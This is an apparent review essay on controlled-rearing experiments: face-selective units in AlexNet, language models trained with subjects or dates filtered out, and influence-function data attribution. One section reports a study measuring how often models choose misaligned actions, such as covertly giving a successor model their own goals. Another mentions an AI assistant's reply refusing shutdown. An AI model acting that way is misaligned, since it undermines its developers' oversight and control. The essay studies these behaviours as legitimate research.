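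People recognise upright faces much better than inverted ones, and the difference is smaller for most objects. In the ordinary AlexNet, the two most face-selective channels responded more strongly to 20 upright faces than to the same faces upside down, but the deprived network's channels showed no significant difference. The deprived network's activations for faces were also more similar to its activations for bowling pins, a category neither network had trained on, than the ordinary network's were. Xu and colleagues conclude that features learned from objects are enough to produce a rough preference for faces, and that seeing faces then makes the processing specific to them.

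Other work supports both parts of this account. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* describes monkey neurons whose preference for faces can be predicted from their responses to other objects, though the prediction uses a network trained on images that included some faces. In *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization* (2026), networks trained to identify a larger number of upright faces from one ethnic group became more specialised for such faces, while their performance on inverted faces and faces from other groups stayed low.

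### Selective units without training

Training on objects may not have produced the face-selective channels in the deprived AlexNet if an untrained network can respond more strongly to faces too. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random weights and tested it without training. They showed it 200 greyscale images from each of six classes (faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs), matched for brightness, contrast, size and position.

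Each position in a channel counted as a separate unit, giving 13 × 13 × 256, or 43,264, units in the last convolutional layer. A unit was face-selective if it responded more to faces than to each of the other five classes (p < 0.001 for each comparison). Over 100 random networks, an average of 250 units in that layer met this criterion. The share of face-selective units rose with depth, from 0.008% in the first layer to 0.047% in the second, 0.491% in the third, 0.534% in the fourth and 0.579% in the fifth.

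The researchers did not correct the threshold for the number of units they tested. Even if no unit distinguished between the classes, about 22 of the 43,264 units would pass a single comparison by chance, and fewer would pass all five, so chance can't explain 250 units. The random network does respond differently to these sets of pictures, but it is harder to say what it responds to.

The responses of the face-selective units depend on the layout of the whole picture, not just on the presence of parts of a face, such as an eye or a patch of skin. The units responded much less to scrambled faces, which had these parts in the wrong places, than to real faces. They also responded much less to texforms, which kept the texture of a face but destroyed its layout. Neither control excited them more than other objects did. The units also responded more to four new sets of faces than to objects, and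 images constructed to excite them had a roughly face-like arrangement of light and dark.

Baek and colleagues measured how strongly each unit preferred faces with a face-selectivity index:

FSI = (R_face − R_other) / √[(σ²_face + σ²_other) / 2]

R is the average response and σ is the standard deviation across images. If a unit averages 6 for faces and 5 for everything else, with a standard deviation of 2 in both cases, the index is 0.5. The untrained units' average index was close to that of neurons in the face regions of monkeys.

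These units also responded less to inverted faces, so the inversion effect can evidently occur without any experience of faces. This makes its absence in the deprived AlexNet harder to interpret. A unit that happens to favour a certain arrangement of light and dark will respond less to the same picture upside down, whether or not the network processes faces in any special way.

### Training on three sets of images

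Baek and colleagues then trained their networks on three versions of ImageNet and looked again for face-selective units after each kind of training. The first, face-reduced version had 500 categories in which they could see no recognisable faces. The second had the ordinary 1,000 categories, in which faces appear but have no label of their own. The third added faces as a labelled category.

| Training | Face-selective units measured | Average selectivity compared with untrained |
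|---|---|---|
| None | 4,267 | – |
| Face-reduced | 2,452 | Lower |
| Ordinary | 3,561 | Lower |
| Faces added | 3,585 | Higher |

Training without faces reduced the number of face-selective units and their selectivity. A classifier that used the units' responses to detect faces also became less accurate. Baek and colleagues compare this with the weak face regions in monkeys raised without seeing faces, and propose that experience sharpens some of the units present before training and eliminates others.

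Selectivity also fell after training on ordinary images, which weakens the comparison with monkeys. The reported effect was, if anything, larger for ordinary images than for the face-reduced set (0.82 against 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1), so a lack of faces can't fully explain the fall. The fall could be a general result of learning to classify objects, which replaces the random filters. The face-reduced set also had half as many categories as the ordinary one. The rise in the third condition is unsurprising because the network was trained to separate faces from everything else, using faces from the study's own image sets.

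### Why the two results differ

Xu and colleagues argue that AlexNet starts with no predisposition towards faces, so its face channels must come from experience with other objects. But a network with random weights still has an architectural prior, and the results from untrained networks show that this prior may already favour faces over some objects. The experiment had no untrained control, so it can't rule out the prior as the source of the deprived AlexNet's two face channels.

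The two groups' results contradict each other less than their conclusions do, because the groups counted different things. The untrained networks had 250 selective units among 256 channels, or about one position per channel, and no single filter produced most of them. The first group's test averages each channel over all 169 positions, which would hide nearly all such units. A channel that slightly prefers faces at every position, however, might pass only that test. Training without faces could therefore eliminate many weakly selective positions while still producing one or two channels with a consistent preference. Neither group reports applying the other's count to its own networks.

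Each position in a channel is counted as a separate unit, but all of them apply the same filter. If one position responds more to faces and its neighbour doesn't, the difference must come mostly from what the pictures show at those two places. This suggests that some units respond to where the light and dark parts of these particular pictures fall. However, Baek and colleagues found that units stayed face-selective when the faces were moved, resized or rotated within limits, which counts against the simplest form of this explanation.

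The choice of competing categories probably matters even more. A unit with arbitrary preferences would have a one in six chance of ranking faces first among six classes, but only a one in 205 chance among the categories Xu and colleagues used. An earlier version of the untrained experiment, reported in *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), still found selective units when it compared faces with 15 other classes, so the result doesn't depend on having only five. But in one comparison using the 2021 pictures, more of the analysed units preferred horns (772) than faces (465), flowers (107), chairs (63) or hands (7).

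Baek and colleagues offer an explanation for such differences. They tested untrained networks on all 1,000 ImageNet categories and found selective units for 39, including gazanias, which are flowers with a ring of petals around a dark centre. Categories tended to have more selective units if their pictures produced similar activations that were clearly separate from those for other categories (a correlation of 0.59). On this view, faces have selective units because their layout is simple and consistent. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports the same kind of selectivity for everyday objects, including beds and chairs.

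The significance thresholds explain less of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues used 0.05 with a correction for multiple tests. If they corrected for all 256 channels, each channel had to reach about 0.0002, which is only five times as strict as 0.001. But their categories had 80 pictures each, against 200 in the other study, and smaller differences can reach significance with more pictures.

### Testing the units on new pictures

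Later researchers have doubted that the untrained units are really face-selective. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, compared a trained and an untrained AlexNet, using pictures that neuroscientists use to find category-selective regions in the brain. In the first fully connected layer, 14.6 per cent of the untrained network's units seemed selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 35.7 per cent of the trained network's. Only the trained units kept their preferences on a second set of pictures.

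In *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, Janini and Cichy (2026) found the same with ResNet-50. They selected units at p below 0.001, the threshold used for the untrained AlexNets, and tested their preferences on two other sets of pictures. The preferences of units in the untrained network and in the early layers of trained networks did not carry over to those sets.

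Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, applied a much stricter threshold to 20 untrained, random networks of four architectures. They required a t value above 7 for each comparison, where t is the difference between two average responses divided by the uncertainty in that difference. No network had units that met this threshold for faces, bodies or scenes. Some units passed when the threshold was lowered to 3, but their preferences did not consistently hold for new pictures.

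The failure on new pictures is a more serious objection than the failure at a strict threshold, since a weak preference can still be real. It is compatible with Baek and colleagues' results on four new sets of faces, because the later tests changed the competing categories as well as the faces. A unit could prefer almost any face to a chair or a horn and still respond as strongly to a body or a printed word as to a face. Random networks therefore contain information that separates faces from some objects, but the evidence that they contain units for faces in general is poor.

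This makes it more likely that training on objects contributed to the channels in the deprived AlexNet, because those channels kept their preference in a second set of pictures. However, that set compared faces only with tools. To settle this, a researcher could measure an AlexNet with random weights, train copies of it on face-free and ordinary image sets of equal size, and test all three networks on several sets of pictures, counting both face-selective channels and face-selective positions.

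Dipani and Ratan Murty also criticise the definition of selectivity. A unit counts as face-selective whether it responds only to faces or responds to all pictures and only slightly more to faces. Xu and colleagues likewise counted channels with ratios of 6.66 and 1.22 as face-selective. Even in trained networks, two standard sets of pictures identified very different units. A report that face units survived deprivation is therefore incomplete unless it includes how strongly the units preferred faces and which pictures were used to find them.

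### Units that form without labels

Removing a category's labels from the training data is a much milder change than removing its examples. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) reports units for human faces, cat faces and human bodies in a network trained on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos, where all three are common. Prince and colleagues trained AlexNet on ordinary ImageNet without labels. Their method, Barlow Twins, works like SimCLR, except that it keeps the network's output values as independent of one another as possible instead of pushing different images apart. The network formed units for faces, bodies, scenes and words, although its training task did not refer to categories.

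The researchers then checked whether the network used these units. They added a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 categories and set the face-selective units to zero, then did the same for each of the other three groups of units. Each change impaired classification of a different set of categories. The correlation between the losses averaged 0.02 across pairs of groups and was −0.21 for faces and scenes. This is better evidence of a function than selectivity alone, and a similar test on the deprived AlexNet would show whether its two weak channels contribute to recognising faces or merely respond to them.

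Researchers disagree about how closely such units resemble the brain's face regions. Janini and Cichy compared eight networks trained without labels with the face region of 32 people across 40 kinds of picture, and found an average correlation of 0.73. The networks' face units also preferred animal faces and objects that look like faces, but only one network's units preferred cartoon faces to objects. Dipani and Ratan Murty compared responses to individual photographs and found that even the best of their 35 trained networks agreed with people much less than people agreed with one another. Averaging over many pictures of one kind hides differences between individual pictures, which may explain much of the disagreement.

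The training task also affects which units form. *Ambient Sound Provides Supervision for Visual Learning* (2016) found 117 object-selective units among 256 in a network trained to recognise scenes, presumably because objects help to identify places. In the longer version of that study, *Learning Sight from Sound* (2017), a network that learned to predict the sound accompanying a video had many units for people. It also had more units for objects that make characteristic sounds than the scene network did, while a network trained on the camera's own motion had only 27 object-selective units. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that networks trained without labels in that period generally had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One that learned to colour in grey pictures had almost no colour detectors, as expected, since its input contained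 no colour and colour can't be assembled from features of the remaining data as a face can.

Number raises the same problem as faces, since ImageNet labels don't say how many things a photograph shows. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* summarises studies that found units preferring particular numbers of items, both in networks trained to recognise objects and in untrained ones. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* compares the two and reports that most number-selective units in the untrained network preferred the smallest or largest numbers tested, and that their responses varied more. Like monkeys, the object-trained network had more units that preferred numbers in between.

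A preference for the largest number may require little more than adding up how much is in the picture. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* describes a network trained only to reconstruct 51,200 simple images of up to 32 objects. Some of its units responded steadily more or steadily less as the number of objects grew, so the network carries information about number without a separate unit for each number. Training on objects thus seems to add units tuned to intermediate numbers, which random weights rarely provide, even though counting was never part of the task.

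## Withholding whole subjects from larger language models

Xu and colleagues removed the faces from ImageNet with the help of two people who looked through the photographs. Larger language models train on tens of billions of words, too many for people to read, so an experimenter who wants to withhold a whole subject has to rely on an automatic filter. The filter will miss some text about the subject (leakage) and delete some useful text (collateral removal). Subjects also overlap. A book about farming may explain heredity in passing, so a filter for genetics has to either let some genetics through or delete the book.

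Cost also limits these experiments. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, estimate that training one model with 6.9 billion weights costs about $35,000. They trained one model per corpus, while Patil and colleagues trained five much smaller models per corpus.

### A model limited to elementary-school material

In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) tried to withhold everything that American schools teach after Grade 5, when pupils are about eleven. They kept 88 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

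The filter worked in stages. It first dropped pages in which more than 5 per cent of the words are ones that people usually learn after the age of 12. Having a large language model grade every page would have cost about $46 million, so the researchers had it grade a sample and trained two cheaper classifiers on the results. They then deleted pages with algebraic notation. Finally, they gave each term w the score

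score(w) = log₂ [ rate of w above Grade 5 / rate of w up to Grade 5 ]

where the rate is the term's share of all tokens at that level. A term that makes up eight in every million tokens of the harder text and one in every million of the easier text scores 3. Pages containing high-scoring terms were the first to go when the researchers cut the corpus to its final size.

The researchers checked the filter on 460 passages from textbooks and school reading lists. It kept none of the passages above Grade 5 and about 35 per cent of the elementary ones. On a second collection of 6,000 harder passages, it kept 2.48 per cent, but only three of those it kept clearly contained concepts beyond Grade 5. The researchers also searched the corpus for 126 advanced phrases, such as "kinetic energy", and found at least one in 0.09 per cent of passages. The corpus is so large that these passages, if they are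 of average length, contain about 79 million tokens, nearly as many as the whole Wikipedia corpus that Patil and colleagues used. The model therefore probably saw some advanced material, although a passage can mention kinetic energy without explaining it.

Collateral removal was much larger, with about 65 per cent of the elementary test passages failing the filter. Sentences in the rejected passages averaged 21.7 words, compared with 13.3 in those that passed, so the filter also withheld long sentences about simple things. The researchers therefore checked that their mathematics questions above and below Grade 5 were equally easy to read.

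LittleLearner, a model with 5 billion weights, was trained on this corpus. A reference model of the same size was trained on unfiltered FineWeb-Edu. LittleLearner described gravity as "the force that pulls everything down" and, without hedging, Schrödinger's cat as "a cat with two faces". Its accuracy dropped sharply on science quiz questions beyond Grade 5, while the reference model was about equally accurate on questions up to and beyond that grade.

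In mathematics, the gap between the two models grew gradually. School grades were a rough guide to how difficult a problem is for a language model. One Grade 6 topic produced subtraction problems no harder than those for Grade 3, so the researchers left it out. LittleLearner was also better at dividing by two-digit numbers than by one-digit numbers, although children learn to divide by one-digit numbers first.

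Li and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 answers to each question, because a model may be able to solve a problem but rarely do so. LittleLearner's results hardly improved after the first hundred samples. At Grade 8, it solved fewer than half as many problems as the reference model according to the main text, or about two-thirds as many according to an appendix. Either figure is much lower than the reference model's, but LittleLearner could still do some Grade 8 mathematics.

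### What LittleLearner could learn later

Larger versions of LittleLearner did better on elementary problems and somewhat better at Grades 6 and 7, but no better at Grade 8. The version with 0.6 billion weights beat its reference model on elementary mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that this was because it didn't use any of its limited capacity on algebra and calculus. It was also trained on far more elementary text for the same total number of tokens, which may explain the result equally well.

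Li and colleagues next fine-tuned the 5-billion-weight model and trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. One copy practised on elementary problems and another on problems from all grades. The two copies did equally well, and neither improved much beyond Grade 5, although the reference model did. They conclude that the original training data imposed the limit. But between stretches of training, they narrowed the practice set to problems the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. This excluded every problem the model never solved, so the all-grades copy may have had little advanced practice.

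Worked examples in the prompt didn't help much either. With three examples, accuracy rose from 34.0 to 36.8 per cent on elementary problems and stayed at about 6 per cent on harder ones. Written explanations of the method made no difference. Nobody has yet tried the most obvious way to teach LittleLearner algebra, which is to continue training it on ordinary text about the subject.

All these tests measure behaviour. Li and colleagues leave the study of internal features to future work, and suggest tracking how a model's representations change when it moves from whole numbers to fractions.

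### Filtering out a hazardous subject

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) withheld a much narrower subject, biology that could be relevant to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. They used some of the filtered documents twice to keep the amount of training equal.

The stricter filter deleted every document with at least two terms from a word list, which removed 8.42 per cent of documents in the main stage of training. Much of what it deleted did not need to be removed. When the researchers had a classifier recheck the flagged documents in the final stage, it cleared nearly half of them.

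What the models lacked was hard to measure, because always picking the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test scores 46 per cent, while random guessing would score 25. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a second test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered one on the first test and at chance on the second. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, reading and everyday reasoning.

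In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false text about the subject. This often raised the filtered models' scores, although false text can't teach correct facts. The researchers suspect it made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. A higher score after a change to the data is therefore weak evidence of knowledge unless the test rules out such shortcuts.

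Filtering kept the models from storing facts about the subject during training, but they could still use those facts when they were given in the prompt. They did well on 1,000 new questions when each came with a passage containing the answer, presumably because they had learned to read from the rest of their training data. LittleLearner gained nothing from explanations in its prompt, but its task was harder because it had to apply a method to new numbers rather than copy a fact from a passage.

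O'Brien and colleagues also measured only behaviour, and they raise the open question of what ignorance looks like inside a network. When a filtered model succeeds with a supplied passage, it may be forming features for the withheld concepts as it reads, or it may be matching words in the question to words in the passage. A probe trained on the filtered and unfiltered models' activations could help distinguish these explanations.

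The researchers expect filtering to work for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up from almost any text. Earlier studies had found that removing toxic text sometimes made models less robust after safety training.

### Text about how AI systems behave

Tice and colleagues asked whether a model behaves worse because its training text contains many stories and warnings about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. Their baseline started from the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model.

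For one model, the researchers removed documents about AI from the corpus, along with unfriendly references to other non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000. This removed 9.30 per cent of documents in the main stage. For two others, they left the corpus unfiltered and added a different set of synthetic documents to each, amounting to about 1 per cent of the tokens. In one set, AI systems in high-stakes situations did as their developers intended (aligned behaviour), and in the other they did not (misaligned behaviour).

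Each test question describes a situation and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. For example, a model designing its successor can give the successor the developers' goals or secretly give it the model's own goals. Of the 4,174 questions, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the researchers wrote synthetic documents about the same situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

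The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last two columns are for the same models after post-training on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers, with a prompt describing the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Articles, before | Textbooks, before | Articles, after | Textbooks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
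| AI text removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Misaligned examples added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Aligned examples added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

Adding aligned examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the textbook questions and persisted after post-training. The average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 49 to 45 per cent.

The evidence that ordinary writing about AI does harm is weaker. Removing it lowered the share of misaligned choices by 14 points on the article questions, but the unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position. The researchers showed each question in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would pick the misaligned answer 50 per cent of the time. Position bias may therefore explain some of the unfiltered model's higher share. Adding misaligned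 examples raised the share by only 6 points on the article questions and made almost no difference on the textbook ones.

After post-training, the model that had read extra misaligned examples throughout training chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to correct. When they added the misaligned examples only in the last 1 per cent of training, the model chose misaligned actions on 73.5 per cent of the article questions before post-training, and still chose them more often than the unfiltered model afterwards. Adding aligned examples at the same late point lowered the share before post-training to 0.9 per cent. The late additions used a tenth as many synthetic tokens as the examples spread throughout training, but had a larger immediate effect in both directions, probably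 because the model had just read them.

The aligned documents also resembled the test, since they described similar dilemmas and explained why the AI system chose the better action. Fictional stories with kind and reliable AI characters worked much less well, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the resemblance may be the main reason for the difference. The textbook questions are only a partial check, because the same language model wrote both sets of questions from texts about AI safety. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn from its training text how an AI assistant should answer such questions, but it is weaker evidence of a general change in character, because the aligned documents had little effect on most of the broader personality measures and did not prevent emergent misalignment.

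Each model comes from one seed, so the reported error bars cover differences between prompts but not between training runs. Chance could explain a difference of 6 points but is unlikely to explain one of 36. Post-training can achieve a similar result without any special documents. OLMo-2 7B, a public model of similar size, chose misaligned actions in 7.7 per cent of the article questions with the same prompt, although it differs from these models in too many ways for a controlled comparison.

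Tice and colleagues measured the models' choices but not their internal features. They have released the models and suggest that others compare the models' activations. One could look for a direction in the activations that separates aligned from misaligned actions, then check whether the added documents created it or only changed how strongly it affects the answer.

### Text from before a given date

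A date looks like a cleaner boundary than a subject, since every document has a date. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They removed later additions such as library stamps and web addresses, and built a tokeniser from the old text alone.

To test the boundary, they gave the model descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 and measured

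surprise = −log₂ P(description and year) / number of bytes

For example, if the model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2⁻⁹⁰, its surprise is 0.9 bits per byte. The model's surprise rose for events around 1913 and stayed higher for later ones, while the surprise of Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, stayed roughly flat.

Luo and colleagues also asked directly about 1,744 of the events. The better of their two fine-tuned models gave the right year and some correct detail for 6.2 per cent of events up to the cutoff and 0.1 per cent of later ones. The second figure is weak evidence against leakage, because the model recalls so little of its training text. If leaked text covered one later event in a hundred as well as the corpus covers earlier ones, the model would be expected to recall fewer than one of the 1,168 later events. Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-weight model trained on text from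 before 1931, recalled 34.5 per cent of earlier events, and Luo and colleagues note that it could name the American president of 1936.

Two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, were traced to misdated journals. Library records often date a journal by its first issue, so later volumes of journals founded before 1913 passed the date filter.

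A date cutoff removes newer language from the training text as well as newer knowledge. When the researchers rewrote a test of everyday reasoning in older English, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent, while that of the modern model Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2 to 54.0. A low score on a modern test may therefore reflect unfamiliar language as much as missing facts. Llama is a poor reference model because it differs from TypewriterLM in its training procedure as well as the date of its text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a date-limited model of Classical Chinese, also stresses the need for a control model when interpreting a rise in perplexity on later text.

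Families of models with successive cutoffs offer a closer comparison. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish from before 1918, describes several such families, including TiMaGPT, twelve small English models trained from scratch on text from before cutoff years between 2011 and 2022. A researcher could take the first model whose text covers a new event or technology, look for a feature that responds to it, and then test for the same feature in the previous model. Luo and colleagues' tests of TypewriterLM measure only its behaviour, so they don't show whether it lacks features for later ideas or can assemble them from older ones.

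## Using influence functions to choose what to remove

A date cutoff, like a filter for biology or for faces, tests a guess that researchers made before training. Misra and Mahowald's experiment could not have found any kind of sentence that they didn't already suspect of helping their models accept "a beautiful five days". Patil and colleagues made no guesses about indirect evidence, but their results don't show which of the remaining sentences helped.

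A researcher using influence functions first scores the training examples by their effect on a behaviour, then looks at what the highest-scoring ones have in common. Barez and colleagues call this gradient-based data attribution, and distinguish it from searching the corpus for text that matches a model's output word for word. They suggest it could guide filters that keep unwanted mechanisms from forming in later models.

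The top-ranked examples may be ones that no keyword search would find. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) scored training text for its influence on a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the top 20 passages shared short phrases with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. In a model with 52 billion weights, the top passages shared few words with the reply, and one came from a story about a man close to death in a desert. Nobody retrained the large model without these passages, so they are only candidate causes of the reply.

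### The formula

Training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average error over N examples. Suppose one example z counted for slightly more, so that training minimised the average error plus ε times the error on z. The influence of z on a measure f is the rate at which f changes as ε increases from zero:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

L(z, θ) is the model's error on z, and ∇L(z, θ) lists how fast that error rises as each weight increases. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives, which describe how sharply the average error curves as the weights move. Multiplying ∇L(z, θ) by the inverse, H⁻¹, converts it into a movement of the weights that is large in directions where the average error is nearly flat and small where it rises steeply. ∇f(θ) lists how fast the measure f changes with each weight, so it converts that movement into a change in f. The minus sign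 is there because counting z more heavily in training lowers its error.

Each example starts with a weight of 1/N in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/N. The predicted change in f is then the influence multiplied by −1/N.

Suppose, for instance, that a model has one weight, θ, its data are 2, 4, 6 and 12, and its error on a number x is (θ − x)²/2. The best θ is the mean, 6. For the example 12, ∇L is 6 − 12 = −6. H is 1 because every example's error has a second derivative of 1. If f is θ, then ∇f is 1 and the influence is −1 × 1 × (−6) = 6. Multiplying by −1/4 gives a predicted change of −1.5.

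The mean of 2, 4 and 6 is 4, so the true change is −2. The estimate of −1.5 is too small in magnitude because it uses the curvature of all four examples, but dropping 12 also removes a quarter of that curvature. Dividing −1.5 by the remaining fraction, 0.75, gives −2.

This error would be negligible for one example in a million, but experimenters usually remove many examples together. The formula adds their separate influences, but the true effect of removing a group generally isn't the sum of the effects of removing each example alone. The example 6 has zero influence because it equals the mean. The formula therefore predicts that dropping both 6 and 12 will lower the mean by 1.5, the same as for dropping 12 alone. But the mean of the remaining examples, 2 and 4, is 3, so the true fall is 3.

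### What EK-FAC replaces

H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 67 million weights it has about 4.5 quadrillion entries, far too many to store or invert. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces H with an approximation that a computer can invert.

The approximation starts from the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as changing linearly with the weights. With the usual loss functions, its curvature is never negative. Damping, which adds a small positive number λ to the curvature in every direction, then guarantees that an inverse exists.

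Next, EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers and simplifies the curvature within each one. The gradient for a weight is the product of the activation entering it and an error signal at its output. EK-FAC assumes these two are independent, which lets it replace the layer's part of H with two much smaller tables, one for the activations and one for the error signals. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has about 590,000 weights, so its part of H has 348 billion entries, while each of the smaller tables has about 590,000. EK-FAC takes the main directions of curvature from these tables, but remeasures the amount of curvature along each direction using gradients from individual examples.

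A researcher can compute ∇fᵀH⁻¹ once and multiply it by the gradient of each training example. This takes much less compute than retraining once per example, but computing gradients for a whole corpus still takes about as much compute as training the model. Grosse and colleagues therefore searched only a fraction of the training text.

### Why the estimates need checking

The formula assumes that a single best set of weights exists and that training has reached it. A large network has many sets that fit the data equally well, and training usually stops before reaching any of them. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the original formula is then undefined. The damped version is defined but estimates something other than the effect of retraining.

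Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared influence estimates with the results of retraining without one example. The estimates matched retraining well for logistic regression, a simple model with a single best solution, but poorly for neural networks. The researchers divided the disagreement into five parts, three of which accounted for most of it.

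Part of the gap between the influence estimate and actual retraining comes from the starting point, because a network retrained from new random weights may reach a quite different solution, while the estimate concerns solutions close to the existing weights. Damping also holds the weights near their current values. Because the original training stopped early, retraining to the optimum includes the effect of training for longer, which is unrelated to the missing example. The other two parts of the gap, the straight-line approximation and numerical error in computing the inverse, were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

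Bae and colleagues conclude that the estimates accurately approximate a different quantity, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It describes how the trained network would change if one training example counted for more or less, while the network's weights and its outputs on the training data stayed close to their current values.

Once an attention head has formed, a small adjustment to the finished weights may barely affect it, even if the head would never have formed without certain examples. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits for this reason. Also, when ten thousand sentences teach the same thing, each may have little influence even though removing all of them would do serious harm. A researcher can therefore use influence scores to choose what to remove, but has to retrain to find out what the removal does.

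### Influence on a single attention head

Most studies of influence take f to be the model's error on some text or the probability of a particular answer. In Mechanistic Data Attribution, Chen and colleagues instead let f measure what one attention head does and include only that head's weights in the formula. They studied induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and the previous-token heads that supply them with information.

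For a previous-token head, f is the average attention it gives to the preceding token in random sequences. For an induction head, f is how much the head's own output raises the score of the token it should copy, in random sequences that repeat. The second measure covers both finding the right token and copying it. Duplicating training samples had a weaker effect when the researchers chose them using a measure of attention alone.

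They trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights and saved checkpoints often enough to follow each head as it formed. To reduce computation, they scored only the samples in a window of training around the steep rise in the head's score. For the induction head in the smallest model, the window ran from step 1,000 to step 1,999 and contained 1,024,000 samples. They selected the top 100,000.

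In the deletion runs, they masked the gradients of the selected samples so these samples did not affect the weights. In the duplication runs, they inserted extra copies of the selected samples at a chosen step. They describe the selected share as at most 10 per cent, but their listed settings imply about 12 per cent for duplication in the largest model. As a control, they deleted or duplicated the same number of randomly chosen samples.

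Deleting the high-influence samples delayed or weakened the rise in the head's score, and duplicating them made the rise start sooner. Random deletions and duplications had little effect. So the ranking identified samples that affect how fast these heads form, despite the theoretical reasons for doubt.

But the altered and unaltered runs ended with similar head scores, so the only thing the deletions changed was when the heads formed. This is less surprising given that the top tenth of the samples accounted for at most half of the total positive influence, so at least half remained after the deletion. Influential samples were also spread evenly through the window. When Chen and colleagues replaced those from one stretch with influential samples from earlier or later stretches, the replacements worked too, so no particular batch triggered the heads.

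In a more extreme run, they masked a random 95 per cent of the samples, and the head's score still rose noticeably. Masking reduces the number of samples in each update but not the number of updates, and Aoyama and colleagues had already found that induction heads can form with only 16 sequences per update. A small random share of ordinary text is therefore enough for the head to keep developing. The remaining 5 per cent still contained repetition, so the run doesn't show that a head could form without it.

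A full controlled-rearing experiment would remove the selected kind of text throughout training. The deletions here covered only the window, which for the smallest model's induction head began after 1,000 steps of unaltered training.

### Repetitive text and in-context learning

The samples that ranked highest for induction heads were extremely repetitive. They included LaTeX, the markup scientists use to typeset mathematics; XML files in which long strings of characters recur under different labels; computer code; database rows; and meaningless strings, such as "Aczg" repeated over and over. Someone cleaning a corpus might well discard much of this.

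This agrees with the finding by Aoyama and colleagues that induction heads need repeated pairs of tokens that are reliable enough to copy. But repeated pairs don't fully explain the effect. Chen and colleagues built a stricter control from samples with the same inserted two- and three-token repeats, also matched for subject area and unpredictability. Duplicating these samples helped less than duplicating the ones selected by influence scores. The difference might come from the distance between repeats or the number of different patterns in a sample, but the experiment doesn't separate such possibilities.

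The researchers also tried to reproduce the useful patterns in new text. They had a large language model describe the structure of the smallest model's top 2,000 samples and write programs to generate more text of the same kind. Inserting this text raised the induction-head score at the end of the window by 10 to 16 per cent in the four models. In the 160-million-weight model, patterns from the smallest model raised the score from 0.508 to 0.558, while patterns from the larger model itself raised it only to 0.521. The structure of the text therefore seems to matter more than its subject.

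Samples chosen for one induction head also affected others. In the smallest model, high-influence samples for different induction heads overlapped heavily, and those chosen for one head scored roughly ten times higher on other induction heads than on most unrelated heads. In the 160-million-weight model, some heads grew weaker after an intervention while others grew stronger, and one head's score fell by 0.26. A researcher who follows only one head could mistake a drop like this for the loss of copying in the whole network.

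To see whether the interventions affected in-context learning, Chen and colleagues measured

in-context score = error at token 500 − average error over the first 50 tokens

The score is negative if the model predicts better with more context. For example, if the error is 3.0 at token 500 and averages 5.0 over the first 50 tokens, the score is −2.0. On Wikipedia text, deletion weakened in-context learning and held back the induction heads at the same time, and duplication strengthened both.

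Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. The experiment shows that changing these samples affects both the heads and in-context learning, but the samples could affect in-context learning in another way. For example, repetitive text may also train other heads to use the context. The researchers acknowledge that such hidden causes are possible. Switching off the induction heads in the duplication runs would help test this. If the gain in in-context learning disappeared, the gain probably depends on those heads.

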